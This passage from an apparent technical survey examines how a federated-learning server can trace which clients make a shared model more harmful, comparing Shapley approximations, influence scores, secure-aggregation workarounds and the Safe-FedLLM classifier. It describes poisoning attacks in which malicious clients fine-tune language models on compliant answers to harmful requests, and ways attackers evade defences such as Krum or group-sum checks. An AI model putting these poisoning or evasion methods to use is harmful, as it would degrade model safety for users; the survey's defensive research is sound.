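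Projections also reveal less about the clients' data. When Cheng and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from clients' gradients, the quality of the reconstructions fell from 31.5 decibels with full gradients to 11.2 with projections of 1,024 numbers, which made the images clinically unreadable. They note that this is not a formal privacy guarantee.

### Skipping measurements

GTG-Shapley, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, samples joining orders and skips measurements that should hardly change the scores. They use accuracy as the utility, and the method makes three changes to plain sampling:

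- If accuracy barely changed over the round, the server skips the round and gives every client zero.
- Within an order, the server stops measuring once the clients that have joined so far reach nearly the accuracy of the full group. The remaining clients get zero for that order.
- The server rotates the clients through the first few positions and draws the rest of the order at random. Early positions matter most because the first clients to join usually raise accuracy the most.

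Sampling ends when the estimates differ by less than 5%, on average, from those after each of the previous ten orders.

Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley on handwritten digits, divided among ten clients in five ways. With IID data, it was 7.4 times as fast as the next-fastest method and about as accurate. Its estimates were within 0.01 of the values from full retraining in every setting except the one in which each client had mostly two of the digits. Skipping rounds made the method 1.2 to 3 times as fast, and rotating the early positions made it more accurate in all five settings.

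The rule for skipping whole rounds and the rule for cutting orders short both rely on accuracy rising steadily as clients join, but harm can rise and fall within one round. Suppose client A's update raises H by 0.2 and client B's lowers it by 0.2, in whatever order they join. H ends the round where it began, so the server skips the round and gives both clients zero instead of 0.2 and −0.2. Turning off the rule for whole rounds would not help, because the rule for orders first compares the same two values and would stop every order before the first client joined. The server could instead decide which rounds to skip by adding up the absolute values of the influence scores. Here the total would be 0.4, so the server would keep the round.

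GTG-Shapley also re-averages the weights within each coalition, but a server tracing harm can use fixed weights without changing the rest of the method.

*DPVS-Shapley* (Yin, Guo and Qin, 2024) reduces the number of test examples instead of the number of coalitions. Once the model has classified an example correctly in several consecutive rounds, the server treats it as easy. The server tests only a sample of the easy examples and assumes that the model still classifies the rest correctly. Between about 30% and 90% of examples were easy, depending on the data set.

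For harm, the easy examples would be requests that the model has always refused, and a new attack would show up on those. If 468 of 520 requests were easy and the server tested a fifth of the easy ones and all of the others, each measurement would take 146 answers instead of 520. But if an update made the model answer 100 of the 468, the server would see only about 20 of those answers and count the rest as refusals. It would have to multiply the number it saw by five to get the right H.

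### Measuring only small coalitions

Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* that accuracy rises quickly with the first client or two and then levels off. In a test with ten clients, coalitions of at most two were enough to estimate all the Shapley values with an error of less than 1%. Their method, IPSS, therefore uses a fixed number of measurements on the smallest coalitions. With ten clients and 32 measurements, it covers only the empty coalition, the ten single clients and about 20 of the 45 pairs, chosen so that each client appears equally often.

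IPSS estimates Shapley values for the whole of training, so the clients must train a new model for each coalition. Wei and colleagues compared it with GTG-Shapley on handwritten characters, using a small fully connected network. The error is the distance from the exact values divided by their overall size, so a method that gave every client zero would have an error of 1:

| Clients | IPSS: time | IPSS: error | GTG-Shapley: time | GTG-Shapley: error | Exact: time |
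|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 258 s | 0.06 | 47 s | 0.90 | 842 s |
| 6 | 329 s | 0.49 | 161 s | 0.89 | 6,496 s |
| 10 | 568 s | 0.02 | 1,086 s | 0.85 | 95,985 s |

GTG-Shapley did barely better here than giving every client a score of zero, although Liu and colleagues had found it close to the exact Shapley values on a similar task. Its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the data or the implementation.

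Wei and colleagues could not calculate exact Shapley values for 100 clients, so they gave some clients no data and others identical data. They then checked whether the clients with no data scored zero and those with identical data received equal scores. IPSS had the smallest errors on both checks and took only 2.4 times as long as it did with 20 clients.

A server could apply the same selection to stored updates without retraining. For harm, though, small coalitions may be the wrong ones to measure. In the earlier example, any two of three colluders are enough to make the model answer a dangerous request. If seven harmless clients are added, each colluder's Shapley value is 1/3. Even if IPSS measured all 45 pairs, it would give each colluder only 0.022, because it ignores the many larger coalitions in which a second colluder joins the first. If the attack needed all three colluders, IPSS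 would give each of them zero after measuring the same pairs.

### Grouping similar clients

HGS-Shapley, from Cheng and colleagues, reduces the number of players. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It projects each client's gradient to 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 for text. For 100 clients, their proof limits the error in the squared distances between gradients to about 27%, with high probability.
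2. It sorts the clients into about √m clusters with similar gradients, using the standard k-means algorithm. That makes 10 clusters for 100 clients and 31 for 1,000.
3. It treats each cluster as one player and estimates its Shapley value from 50 random joining orders, measuring the loss on validation data after each cluster joins.
4. It divides each cluster's value among the members. For each member, it takes the inner product s_i of the client's full gradient with the validation gradient. Members with s_i at or below zero get nothing, and the others get shares in proportion to exp(s_i/0.05), if the validation gradient has length 1. When no member of a cluster qualifies, the server spreads the cluster's value over the other clusters.

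The third step takes 500 measurements for 100 clients and 1,550 for 1,000. Cheng and colleagues calculate that 14 orders would be enough for an error of 0.05 when a cluster's effects span a range of 0.1, but that error is half the range. By the same formula, the 50 orders they use reduce the error to about a quarter of the range.

The fourth step exaggerates differences within a cluster. Clients with inner products of 1 and 0.75 get shares in a ratio of 148 to 1, although a linear approximation would put the ratio of their effects at 4 to 3. A client that damages the model also gets a score of zero, the same as one that does nothing.

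Cheng and colleagues tested the method on photographs with 16 clients, chest X-rays with 100, handwritten characters with 500 and forum posts with 1,000. "Long-run sampling" in the table uses 10,000 joining orders. The AUROC is for separating malicious clients from honest ones:

| Data | Method | Rank correlation with Shapley values | AUROC | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Cosine similarity | 0.355 | 0.550 | 0.55 |
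| | GTG-Shapley | 0.810 | 0.840 | 12.4 |
| | HGS-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.5 |
| | Exact Shapley | 1.000 | 1.000 | 18,500 |
| X-rays | Fed-Influence | 0.685 | 0.780 | 65.4 |
| | GTG-Shapley | 0.782 | 0.840 | 310.5 |
| | HGS-Shapley | 0.965 | 0.985 | 14.2 |
| | Long-run sampling | 0.990 | 0.990 | 19,200 |
| Characters | Cosine similarity | 0.355 | 0.650 | 0.80 |
| | GTG-Shapley | 0.795 | 0.850 | 240.2 |
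| | HGS-Shapley | 0.952 | 0.980 | 7.4 |
| | Long-run sampling | 0.988 | 0.985 | 9,500 |
| Forum posts | Cosine similarity | 0.185 | 0.550 | 1.80 |
| | HGS-Shapley | 0.941 | 0.970 | 25.5 |
| | Long-run sampling | 0.985 | 0.980 | 24,000 |

On these figures, HGS-Shapley is almost as good as long-run sampling and takes about a thousandth of the time. Scores based on cosine similarity are fast but nearly useless. HGS-Shapley also recognised valuable outliers well. Ten of the 100 simulated hospitals had the only X-rays of some rare condition, and HGS-Shapley ranked them above other honest hospitals with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.795 for GTG-Shapley and 0.650 for Fed-Influence.

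The method needs clients whose data differ. With IID data the clusters become arbitrary, and the rank correlation fell to 0.45. It also fell, to 0.68, when clients had to severely clip their gradients, a common protection against oversized updates.

In two attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the method. In the first, it aligned its gradient with the validation gradient before adding the poison. In the second, it enlarged the part of its gradient that helped with validation and hid a backdoor in a perpendicular direction. The AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.94 under the first attack and to 0.92 under the second. The second drop is surprisingly small, because a larger inner product should give the attacker an exponentially larger share of its cluster's value.

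### Inconsistencies in the HGS-Shapley results

Several of these figures are the same in experiments that should give different results. Cosine similarity has the same results to three decimal places on photographs and characters for rank correlation, average error and the AUROC for valuable outliers, although the data and the number of clients are quite different. In the earlier comparison of attacks, GTG-Shapley and HGS-Shapley each score the same on corrupted forum posts as on the backdoor in handwritten characters for AUROC, F1 score (another measure of detection) and the average values of malicious and valuable clients.

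The same comparison lists each client's share under equal weighting as 0.010 in all three attacks. That is correct for 100 clients, but if the shares sum to 1, it should be 0.002 for 500 clients and 0.001 for 1,000. Some rows may have been copied by mistake.

The speed-ups in the text also differ from those in the results table:

| Comparison with HGS-Shapley | In the text | From the table |
|---|---|---|
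| Long-run sampling, 100 clients | 1,200 times slower | 1,350 times |
| Long-run sampling, 1,000 clients | 6,700 times slower | 940 times |
| GTG-Shapley, 100 clients | 12 times slower | 22 times |

An appendix gives the second and third ratios as 940 and 22, matching the table. It also says that GTG-Shapley works on pairwise similarities between gradients. Liu and colleagues' GTG-Shapley algorithm does not use these similarities, so the comparison may not have used the right method.

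Cheng and colleagues also tested HGS-Shapley with parts removed. Without the rule that gives nothing to members with a non-positive inner product, the AUROC on X-rays fell from 0.99 to 0.50, so the method seems to detect attackers almost entirely by the sign of that inner product, a first-order influence score. But when they kept the rule and put all the clients into a single cluster, the AUROC was only 0.62. Clustering does not change which clients have a non-positive inner product, so if the round as a whole lowered the loss, one cluster should have exposed the same attackers as ten.

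An operator can learn little from the running times about how much computing it takes to trace harm. With 100 clients, 500 measurements took 14.2 seconds, or at most 28 milliseconds each. That is too short to process the server's roughly 22,000 validation X-rays, so each measurement presumably used a small batch. If each measurement instead counted harmful answers to 520 requests, the model would have to generate 260,000 answers per round, which would take almost two hours at the speed assumed above.

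An operator could replace the validation loss with H and the validation gradient with g, but Cheng and colleagues did not test how well the method would then find clients that made a model more harmful.

### Choosing a method by the size of the round

For three clients, exact Shapley values are practical to compute with any harm function. The server already measures H before and after the round, so only six of the eight measurements are extra. With generated answers, those six take about 80 seconds, plus the judge's time.

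For ten clients, the server can compute influence scores in every round and exact Shapley values only when those scores are large. Computing the Shapley values for one round takes about an hour with log-probabilities. Leave-one-out scores need only 11 measurements, which take two and a half minutes with generated answers, but they can miss harm that several clients cause together.

Exact Shapley values are impossible to compute for 100 clients, but the server could treat the eight clients with the highest influence scores as separate players and the other 92 as a single player. This gives 2⁹ = 512 coalitions, about as many measurements as HGS-Shapley needs, and does not depend on good clusters. The method would miss colluders whose individual influence scores are all low, and none of these papers tests it.

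For 1,000 clients, the practical choice is to compute one gradient, g, and its inner product with each client's update, then take leave-one-out measurements for a handful of suspects. The server can compute g before the updates arrive, then score each update on arrival and add the update to a running total, so it needs to store only the suspects' updates. However, clients in rounds of this size are usually phones, and if they use secure aggregation, the server never receives individual updates.

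## Scoring clients when the server sees only summed updates

All the scores described so far need more than the combined update. An influence score uses Δ_i, and leave-one-out scores and Shapley values use sums of updates from some of the clients. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of all the clients' updates in a round. It can measure how far H rose in the round, but it cannot tell which clients caused the rise.

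The server can recover some of the missing information from sums over smaller groups, but this weakens the privacy that secure aggregation provides. It can also ask the clients to take the measurements themselves, but then it relies on them to report honestly.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Because a single client's update can leak private data, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a protocol in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

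Suppose three clients have the numbers 5, 2 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second clients agree on the mask 30, the first and third on 50, and the second and third on 20. The first sends 5 + 30 + 50 = 85. The second sends 2 − 30 + 20 = −8, which wraps around to 92, and the third sends 4 − 50 − 20 = −66, which becomes 34. Each number on its own looks random to the server, but the total is 211, which wraps around to 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4.

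If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the clients hold shares of one another's secrets that let the server rebuild the missing masks if more than half of the clients cooperate. Each client also adds a second mask, which keeps its update hidden if it arrives after the server has rebuilt the missing masks. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

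### Inferring a client's effect from attendance

When only some clients take part in each round, the server can score them by comparing rounds. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, ranked clients using only the accuracy of each round's model and a record of which clients took part. Clients gain a point when their round improves the model more than the previous round did. They lose a point when it improves the model less than the next round does, and another if it makes the model worse.

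Pejó and colleagues tested this method on image classifiers with 5, 25 and 100 clients, whose labels ranged from entirely random to entirely correct. After 100 rounds, the rankings were better than chance in all 12 experiments, but less accurate with more clients. A server could use the change in H instead of accuracy, although they did not test that. The method gives no information when every client joins every round, which is common when the clients are organisations.

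### Estimating one client's update with FedAttr

In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) assume that the server may request summed updates from groups of clients it chooses, provided each group is large enough. They want to find clients that breached a licence by training on certain documents. The documents' owner has watermarked them, either by having a language model reword them with a secret preference for certain tokens or by adding invented facts. A model trained on the documents learns the preference or the facts, which the owner can test for.

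In the main experiments, ten clients trained adapters for a three-billion-parameter Llama model over five rounds. Three of them had data that were 20% watermarked. FedAttr scores each client i as follows:

1. In each round, the server draws five random groups of six clients that include i and five random groups of five that do not. It obtains the sum of the updates in each group.
2. It subtracts the average of the second set of sums from the average of the first. Any other client is equally likely to be among the five others in either kind of group, so on average only Δ_i remains.
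3. The documents' owner adds this estimate to the current global model, runs the watermark test, and subtracts the global model's own test score.
4. After the last round, the owner adds up the client's scores, divides the total by the square root of the number of rounds, and flags the client if the result exceeds 4.

The estimate is noisy because the differences between the other clients' updates do not cancel exactly, although what the updates have in common does. By Zhang and colleagues' variance formula, the error with these settings is about as large as the typical difference between another client's update and the average of the others. Non-IID data make these differences larger and the estimate worse.

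The subtraction in the third step is necessary because the global model has already learned the watermark from earlier rounds. Suppose the model scores 2 on the test in each of five rounds. A client whose updates add nothing would also score 2 each time, for a combined score of 10/√5 = 4.5, and the owner would flag it. Even with the clients' exact updates, Zhang and colleagues wrongly flagged 57% of honest clients when they left out the subtraction, and up to 71% with another way of merging adapters.

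### Combining weak evidence over many rounds

The fourth step is Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine independent test results. If each round's score has a mean of m and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total over T rounds has a mean of Tm. Its standard deviation is only √T, because the noise partly cancels. Dividing the total by √T gives a score with a mean of m√T and a standard deviation of 1.

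A signal of 0.3 standard deviations is too weak to notice in one round, but it grows to 3 when 100 rounds are combined. An honest client has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring that high. The average combined score would take about 178 rounds to reach FedAttr's threshold of 4. The watermarks were much easier to detect. Their average scores were above 3.3 in every round, so the combined score passed 4 by the second round.

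The method also accumulates small biases. If an honest client's data raise its score by an average of 0.1 per round, its combined score is 1 after 100 rounds and 4 after 1,600. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a watermarked client falls exponentially with the number of rounds. But their guarantee for honest clients with any such bias weakens as rounds accumulate, unless the threshold also rises. Errors must also be independent across rounds, because an error that recurs in every round grows as fast as the signal.

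### FedAttr's results and costs

FedAttr found every watermarked client and flagged no honest ones, with both kinds of watermark and both ways of merging adapters. Over three runs of each combination, it correctly classified watermarked clients 36 times and honest clients 84 times. It also made no errors with up to 100 clients. When it used two groups of each kind per client instead of five, it wrongly flagged 29% of honest clients.

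Strongly non-IID data lowered the detection rate to 67%, but using ten rounds instead of five restored it to 100%. When the data were even more uneven, FedAttr also flagged 11% of honest clients. The signal was much weaker when only 5% of a client's data were watermarked, with an average combined score of 4.74.

Zhang and colleagues put the overhead at 5 minutes for 500 group sums and 27 minutes for the watermark tests, or 6.3% of the 8.5-hour training time. This probably leaves out most of the communication. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, masks cancel only within the group that agreed on them, so each sum needs a separate run of the protocol. Each client belongs to an average of 55 groups per round, so at two bytes per parameter it would upload about 2.7 GB per round instead of 48 MB. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted numbers, could avoid the repeated uploads.

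### How much the group sums reveal

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much one estimate reveals about a client's update in one round. The limit is proportional to d*/N, where d* is the number of independent directions in which the clients' updates vary and N is the number of other clients in each group. With the default settings, its main term is 0.85 bits per direction, and the adapter has 24 million parameters. Using 20 groups of each kind makes the estimate more accurate but raises the term to 1.66 bits, because the noise in the estimate also hides the update. The proof assumes IID data. It limits mutual information, which measures average leakage and gives no worst-case guarantee, as *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) notes.

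A more serious problem is that the server receives far more than one estimate. To score all ten clients, it collects 100 sums of the same ten updates in each round, which gives it 100 equations with ten unknowns. It can almost certainly solve these exactly. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) showed that sums over randomly chosen clients reveal every individual update after about as many sums as there are clients, if the updates stay the same. Updates normally change between rounds, but FedAttr takes all its sums within a single round.

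According to *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023), a set of sums protects clients only as well as secure aggregation over the smallest group the server can isolate by adding and subtracting the sums. In FedAttr, that group is almost certainly a single client. A curious server could then recover each Δ_i and calculate any of the earlier scores directly, so FedAttr does not preserve the privacy of secure aggregation, although Zhang and colleagues say it does.

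### From watermarks to harmful behaviour

FedAttr accepts any scoring function that gives higher scores to models trained on the data in question, so a server could in principle use H. But Zhang and colleagues tested only for watermarks, and there are several reasons to doubt that H would trace harmful behaviour as well.

Honest clients almost never produce someone else's watermark, but those with medical or legal data can raise H a little in every round, and Stouffer's method adds up these small effects. FedAttr also tests each estimated update at full strength instead of scaling it by its aggregation weight, so the score measures how harmful the update would be on its own.

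FedAttr also assumes that clients follow the protocol. If each sum requires a separate run, an attacker could submit a clean update for the group sums and a harmful one for training, and the masks would hide the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that the server cannot misuse FedAttr to profile clients because only the documents' owner has the key to the watermark. This safeguard would not apply to a server that measures H with its own probe set, which requires no key.

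### Contribution scores that clients calculate themselves

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, avoid group sums altogether. They consider organisations that all take part in every round and want to divide rewards fairly. Each client knows its own update and receives the merged model, so it can build two models that nobody else can:

| Model | Server | Client i | Other clients |
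|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | yes | yes | yes |
| With all updates | yes | yes | yes |
| With only i's update | no | yes | no |
| With all updates except i's | no | yes | no |

The last model gives the client's leave-one-out score. Their first proposal, Fair-Private, averages that score with the effect of adding the client's update alone:

α_i = ½ [v(all) − v(all except i) + v(i alone)]

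The server then rescales these values so that they add up to the total. If H is exactly quadratic, α_i already equals the Shapley value. For client 1 in the earlier numerical example, the two parts are 0.183 and 0.217, which average to the Shapley value of 0.200. For each of hospitals X and Y, the parts are 0 and 20, which average to the correct value of 10. But if a harmful answer requires any two of three colluders, both parts are zero for each colluder. Rescaling is also risky for harm, because positive and negative effects can nearly cancel. If the values add up to 0.1 but the actual change in harm is −0.1, rescaling reverses the sign of every score.

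Since only client i can calculate α_i, the server has to accept the value the client reports. A client can overstate its contribution to earn a larger reward, or report no effect when the server is looking for harm. The clients also need the test data to calculate their scores, so a server tracing harm would have to give its probe set to a possible attacker.

Their second proposal, Everybody-Else, scores each client from the other clients' reports. Each client j reports an estimate of what the others contributed together:

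r_j = ½ [v(all) − v(j alone) + v(all except j)]

With n clients, client i's score is the sum of all the reports except its own, divided by (n − 1)² and then rescaled. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues present this exclusion as protection against manipulation.

In tests on four image data sets with nine clients, both proposals ranked clients much as Shapley values did, with average rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. Leave-one-out scores reached 0.55 to 0.82. Both proposals were also better at identifying a single client with deliberately wrong labels.

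Everybody-Else is still a poor measure of blame. Suppose H is linear and one of ten clients raises harm by 20 while the others have no effect. The harmful client gets 2.22 and each harmless client gets 1.98, so the ranking is right, but the harmless clients together receive 89% of the blame. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues hid this problem by subtracting the lowest score from all the scores before measuring how far they were from Shapley values.

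The protection against manipulation is also incomplete. In the same example, each harmless client truthfully reports that the others contributed 20, and the harmful client should report 0. If it also reports 20, all ten clients get a score of 2. This lowers the harmful client's own score because the rescaling step uses every report, including its own. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can distort one another's scores and suggest using medians or checks for unusual reports.

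### Naming a client or hiding its update

So and colleagues propose a rule that would stop a server from combining sums to expose a client's update. The server may select clients only in fixed batches, so it can never isolate fewer than a chosen number of them. Because the members of a batch always appear together, the rule also prevents any method that relies only on sums from attributing a rise in H to one client.

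FedGT compromises between privacy and identifying harmful clients. The server tests the combined update of each of several overlapping groups, and a decoding algorithm works out which clients best explain the results. For example, with five clients in the groups {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}, the server cannot isolate the combined update of fewer than three clients. If only the first group's model is harmful, clients 1 and 4 are the suspects, but the server cannot tell which is responsible. If both groups' models are harmful, client 2 may be responsible, or one client from each group. More groups would narrow the list but reduce privacy. An operator could use full secure aggregation until H rises and then request group sums, but this would miss an attacker that had already stopped.

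To name a client, the server needs only its score, not its millions of parameters. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, calculate Shapley values on encrypted models and test data. This hides the updates, but the computation is slow even though they avoid the slowest encrypted multiplications and skip some test examples. An influence score should be much faster to compute under encryption because it needs only one inner product per client, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one. The score still reveals something about the client's data, and Pejó and colleagues regard even a ranking of clients by data quality as a privacy leak.

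The operator also has to decide how much evidence justifies revealing a client's name. In *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026), clients take part anonymously, and two servers check that each hidden update is within a size limit. When the servers confirm a fault, a committee reveals a code that links it to other faults by the same unknown client. Only after a set number of linked faults can a second committee help to identify the client. This suits noisy harm scores, because one bad round would not expose an honest hospital. However, VeilFL recognises only duplicate submissions and oversized updates as faults, and the paper explicitly excludes harmful updates that stay within the size limit.

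## Harmful updates that point the same way as harmless ones

A server may be unable to identify which clients are making a language model more harmful, even if it receives every update in full. Training a model to comply with dangerous requests has much in common with training it to be useful, so the updates can look alike. Defences that compare updates with one another can then detect little difference between them. Influence and Shapley scores measure how far an update moves the model towards harmful behaviour, so in principle they could still distinguish harmful clients from harmless ones.

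### Three harmful clients out of ten

Ye and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem, in 2024. They simulated ten clients fine-tuning the version of Llama 2 7B without chat training, each on 500 examples. Seven clients had ordinary conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of chat logs. The other three had harmful requests paired with answers that complied, either taken from BeaverTails, a public safety data set, or generated by another language model. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each took ten training steps on a LoRA adapter.

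Ye and colleagues then gave the model the 520 AdvBench requests and had a judge model, MD-Judge, classify the replies. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, 66.2% of replies were safe without the attack and 26.0% with it. Across the four combinations of honest and harmful data, the attack lowered the share of safe replies by 31 to 55 percentage points. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions fell by at most 0.35 on a ten-point scale.

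Six defences, including Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and DnC, barely helped. DnC removes the updates that stand out most along the direction in which the updates vary most. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the six defences left the share of safe replies between 23.7% and 27.9%. Ye and colleagues put the largest improvement at 4 points, but their results include bigger ones. On a simpler measure that searches replies for refusal phrases, DnC raised the safe share from 30.6% to 45.6% in one combination, still far below the 79.0% without an attack.

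These defences had only three updates to compare in each round, which put them at a disadvantage. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least five updates to tolerate one attacker. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three chosen clients would be malicious, making any honest client the outlier. However, Krum and DnC did little better in larger simulations with 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them malicious. The safe share was at most 15.2% with either defence, compared with about 55% without an attack.

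To find out why the defences failed, Ye and colleagues ran another simulation with six honest clients and four malicious ones, whose data came from five different sources. They plotted the cosine similarity between every pair of updates in round 100. The plot showed no visible grouping of honest and malicious clients, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero. Ye and colleagues give no figures for the similarities, so the updates could all have been nearly parallel or all nearly perpendicular. The plot therefore shows that comparing pairs of updates did not reveal the attackers, but it does not show that the malicious updates closely resembled honest ones.

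Their explanation is that both kinds of client teach the model to answer directly and in detail without refusing. This is especially plausible for a model without chat training, which has to learn from every client how to answer at all. They did not test this explanation separately.

In their remedy, the server fine-tunes the merged model after training, for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some of which show refusals of harmful requests. When another language model wrote these examples, the share of safe replies rose from 26.0% to 84.2%, well above the level without an attack. An operator can therefore repair a model without identifying the malicious clients, but those clients could damage it again if federated training continues.

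### How much harm a cosine of 0.99 allows

Suppose a harmless update h and a malicious update m both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.99. Then

m = 0.99 h + 0.141 n

where n is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to h, and 0.141 is √(1 − 0.99²). The angle between the updates is only about 8 degrees. But if h is perpendicular to the harm gradient g and n points along it, m moves the model by 0.141 in the most harmful direction, whereas h does not move it that way at all.

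In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a typical component of 1/√d along g, which is 0.000316 for an adapter with ten million parameters. The malicious update's component is about 450 times as large. If honest updates were random with respect to g, an influence score would be enough to identify the malicious one.

A defence based on distance would probably keep the malicious update m. The distance between m and h is 0.141, while two honest updates with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart. The malicious update therefore looks more trustworthy than many honest ones by Krum's measure.

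The possible difference in harm shrinks as the updates become more alike. At a cosine similarity of 0.999, the component of m perpendicular to h is at most 0.045, and at 0.9999 it is at most 0.014. If two clients with equal weight send identical updates, any score the server calculates from that round's updates must be the same for both, even if only one client is malicious. Equal scores are correct as a measure of harm, because the two updates have the same effect on the model.

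An attacker who imitates honest updates must therefore usually do less harm per round, as measured by H. This limit does not apply to harm that H does not measure, such as a hidden trigger.

### Honest updates are not random

Detection is harder than the figure of 450 suggests. The harm gradient is the direction that makes compliant answers to harmful requests more likely, partly by strengthening a general habit of answering fluently instead of refusing. If Ye and colleagues' explanation is right, honest clients teach this habit too, so their updates have sizeable components along g that vary from client to client.

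What matters is how widely the honest components vary. Suppose malicious clients' components are 0.141 higher on average than honest ones, and both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The AUROC of an influence score would then be:

| Standard deviation of the components | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 (random directions) | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |

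Combining a client's scores over many rounds reduces random noise, but not stable differences between honest clients.

A server can remove some of the shared component by subtracting a control score, as FLForensics does for classifiers. In a model with two parameters, let the first represent answering directly and the second represent complying with harmful requests in particular. Suppose the gradient for harmful answers is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for harmless answers is (0.8, 0):

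| Client | Update | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Honest, longer update | (1.2, 0) | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0 |
| Malicious | (0.99, 0.141) | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.085 |

When scored on harmful answers alone, the honest client with the longer update appears most harmful. After the subtraction, only the malicious client has a positive score. In a real model, the two gradients would match less closely, and the result would depend on how similar the control answers were to the harmful ones in everything except harm.

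### A classifier trained on labelled updates

A server can learn a harmful direction from examples instead of calculating it from H. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated honest and malicious clients in advance, labelled their updates, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier uses only the changes to LoRA's B matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to a total length of 1. It multiplies each change by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the client is malicious. The sum is an inner product with a learned direction in parameter space, much like an influence score.

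During federated training, the server uses the classifier to reduce the weight of suspicious clients. Tao and colleagues tested three versions:

- Step-Level classifies the client's adapter after every local training step. The client's weight depends on the share of steps that the classifier considers harmless, with recent rounds counting more.
- Client-Level classifies only the adapter at the end of local training and averages the results over the rounds the client has joined.
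- Shadow-Level has each client train an additional adapter that the server never merges into the model. The classifier examines only this adapter, which does not change as the shared model develops.

They repeated Ye and colleagues' experiment with two newer models, again with three malicious clients out of ten and three clients per round. The table gives the percentage of safe replies according to MD-Judge, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data. The Llama 2 results are from Ye and colleagues, who used Krum where Tao and colleagues used Multi-Krum:

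| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66.2 | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| Plain averaging | 26.0 | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | 27.9 | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 18.1 | 61.0 |
| Residual | 23.7 | 12.1 | 45.0 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 16.9 | 67.1 |
| FLAME | – | 18.5 | 61.2 |
| LASA | – | 16.7 | 49.8 |
| Step-Level | – | 76.4 | 58.5 |
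| Client-Level | – | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Shadow-Level | – | 77.1 | 96.9 |

On Llama 3.1, all three versions of Safe-FedLLM restored most or all of the lost safety, while the older defences restored almost none of it. On Qwen, four older defences did better than Step-Level and Client-Level on these data, although all three versions beat every older defence on the other three combinations. Shadow-Level was the only method that restored safety fully on both models.

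The classifier made few mistakes on Llama 3.1. With 30% of clients malicious, Client-Level recognised every malicious update and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 7.5% of honest ones, depending on the data. These percentages are rough estimates because they represent only one to three errors among 40 honest updates, which all came from the same seven clients. With half of the clients malicious, Client-Level wrongly flagged 7% to 17% of honest updates. Shadow-Level made no errors at 30% and almost none at 50%, but it doubled the memory needed for training. The server also has to trust clients to train the additional adapter on the same data as the main one.

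In these experiments, with Llama 3.1 and LMSYS-Chat, the model's helpfulness score rose from 2.72 with no malicious clients to 3.34 when half of the clients trained on BeaverTails. A contribution score based on helpfulness could therefore have rewarded the clients that made the model dangerous. With WildChat, the helpfulness score fell slightly, from 4.17 to 3.88.

### Why labels help when comparisons fail

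A simple model shows how Safe-FedLLM's results can be consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that honest and malicious updates do not form groups. Suppose every update has length 1, and half of its squared length comes from a direction that all clients share. The rest is each client's own variation, except that malicious updates also have a component of 0.141 (2% of their squared length) along a harmful direction.

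Two honest updates then have a cosine similarity of about 0.50, as do an honest and a malicious one, while two malicious updates have a similarity of 0.52. This difference would be invisible on a heat map and would barely affect a defence that relies on similarity. Along the harmful direction, however, the malicious updates are at 0.141 and the honest ones are near zero. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to use that direction, whereas an unsupervised comparison gives it no more weight than any of the millions of others.

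Tao and colleagues also plot the updates, and the honest and malicious ones form separate groups. The plot is weaker evidence than the classifier's results, because they used the labels to choose its axes, which can exaggerate the separation. The classifier, by contrast, was tested on updates outside its training data.

### Recognising harms outside the training data

Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on the same four data sets that the simulated clients used, excluding the clients' own examples. They did not test it on a kind of harm missing from its training data. It might have learned to distinguish BeaverTails from chat logs by topic or style. If so, it could miss a client that spreads a different harm, and it could flag an honest client whose data resemble BeaverTails, such as a charity whose data contain many harmful requests and careful refusals.

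Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier trained for one model may not work for another, and that it becomes less precise as the shared model changes. Step-Level and Client-Level therefore stop updating the clients' weights after round 20, so they would miss a client whose data became harmful later.

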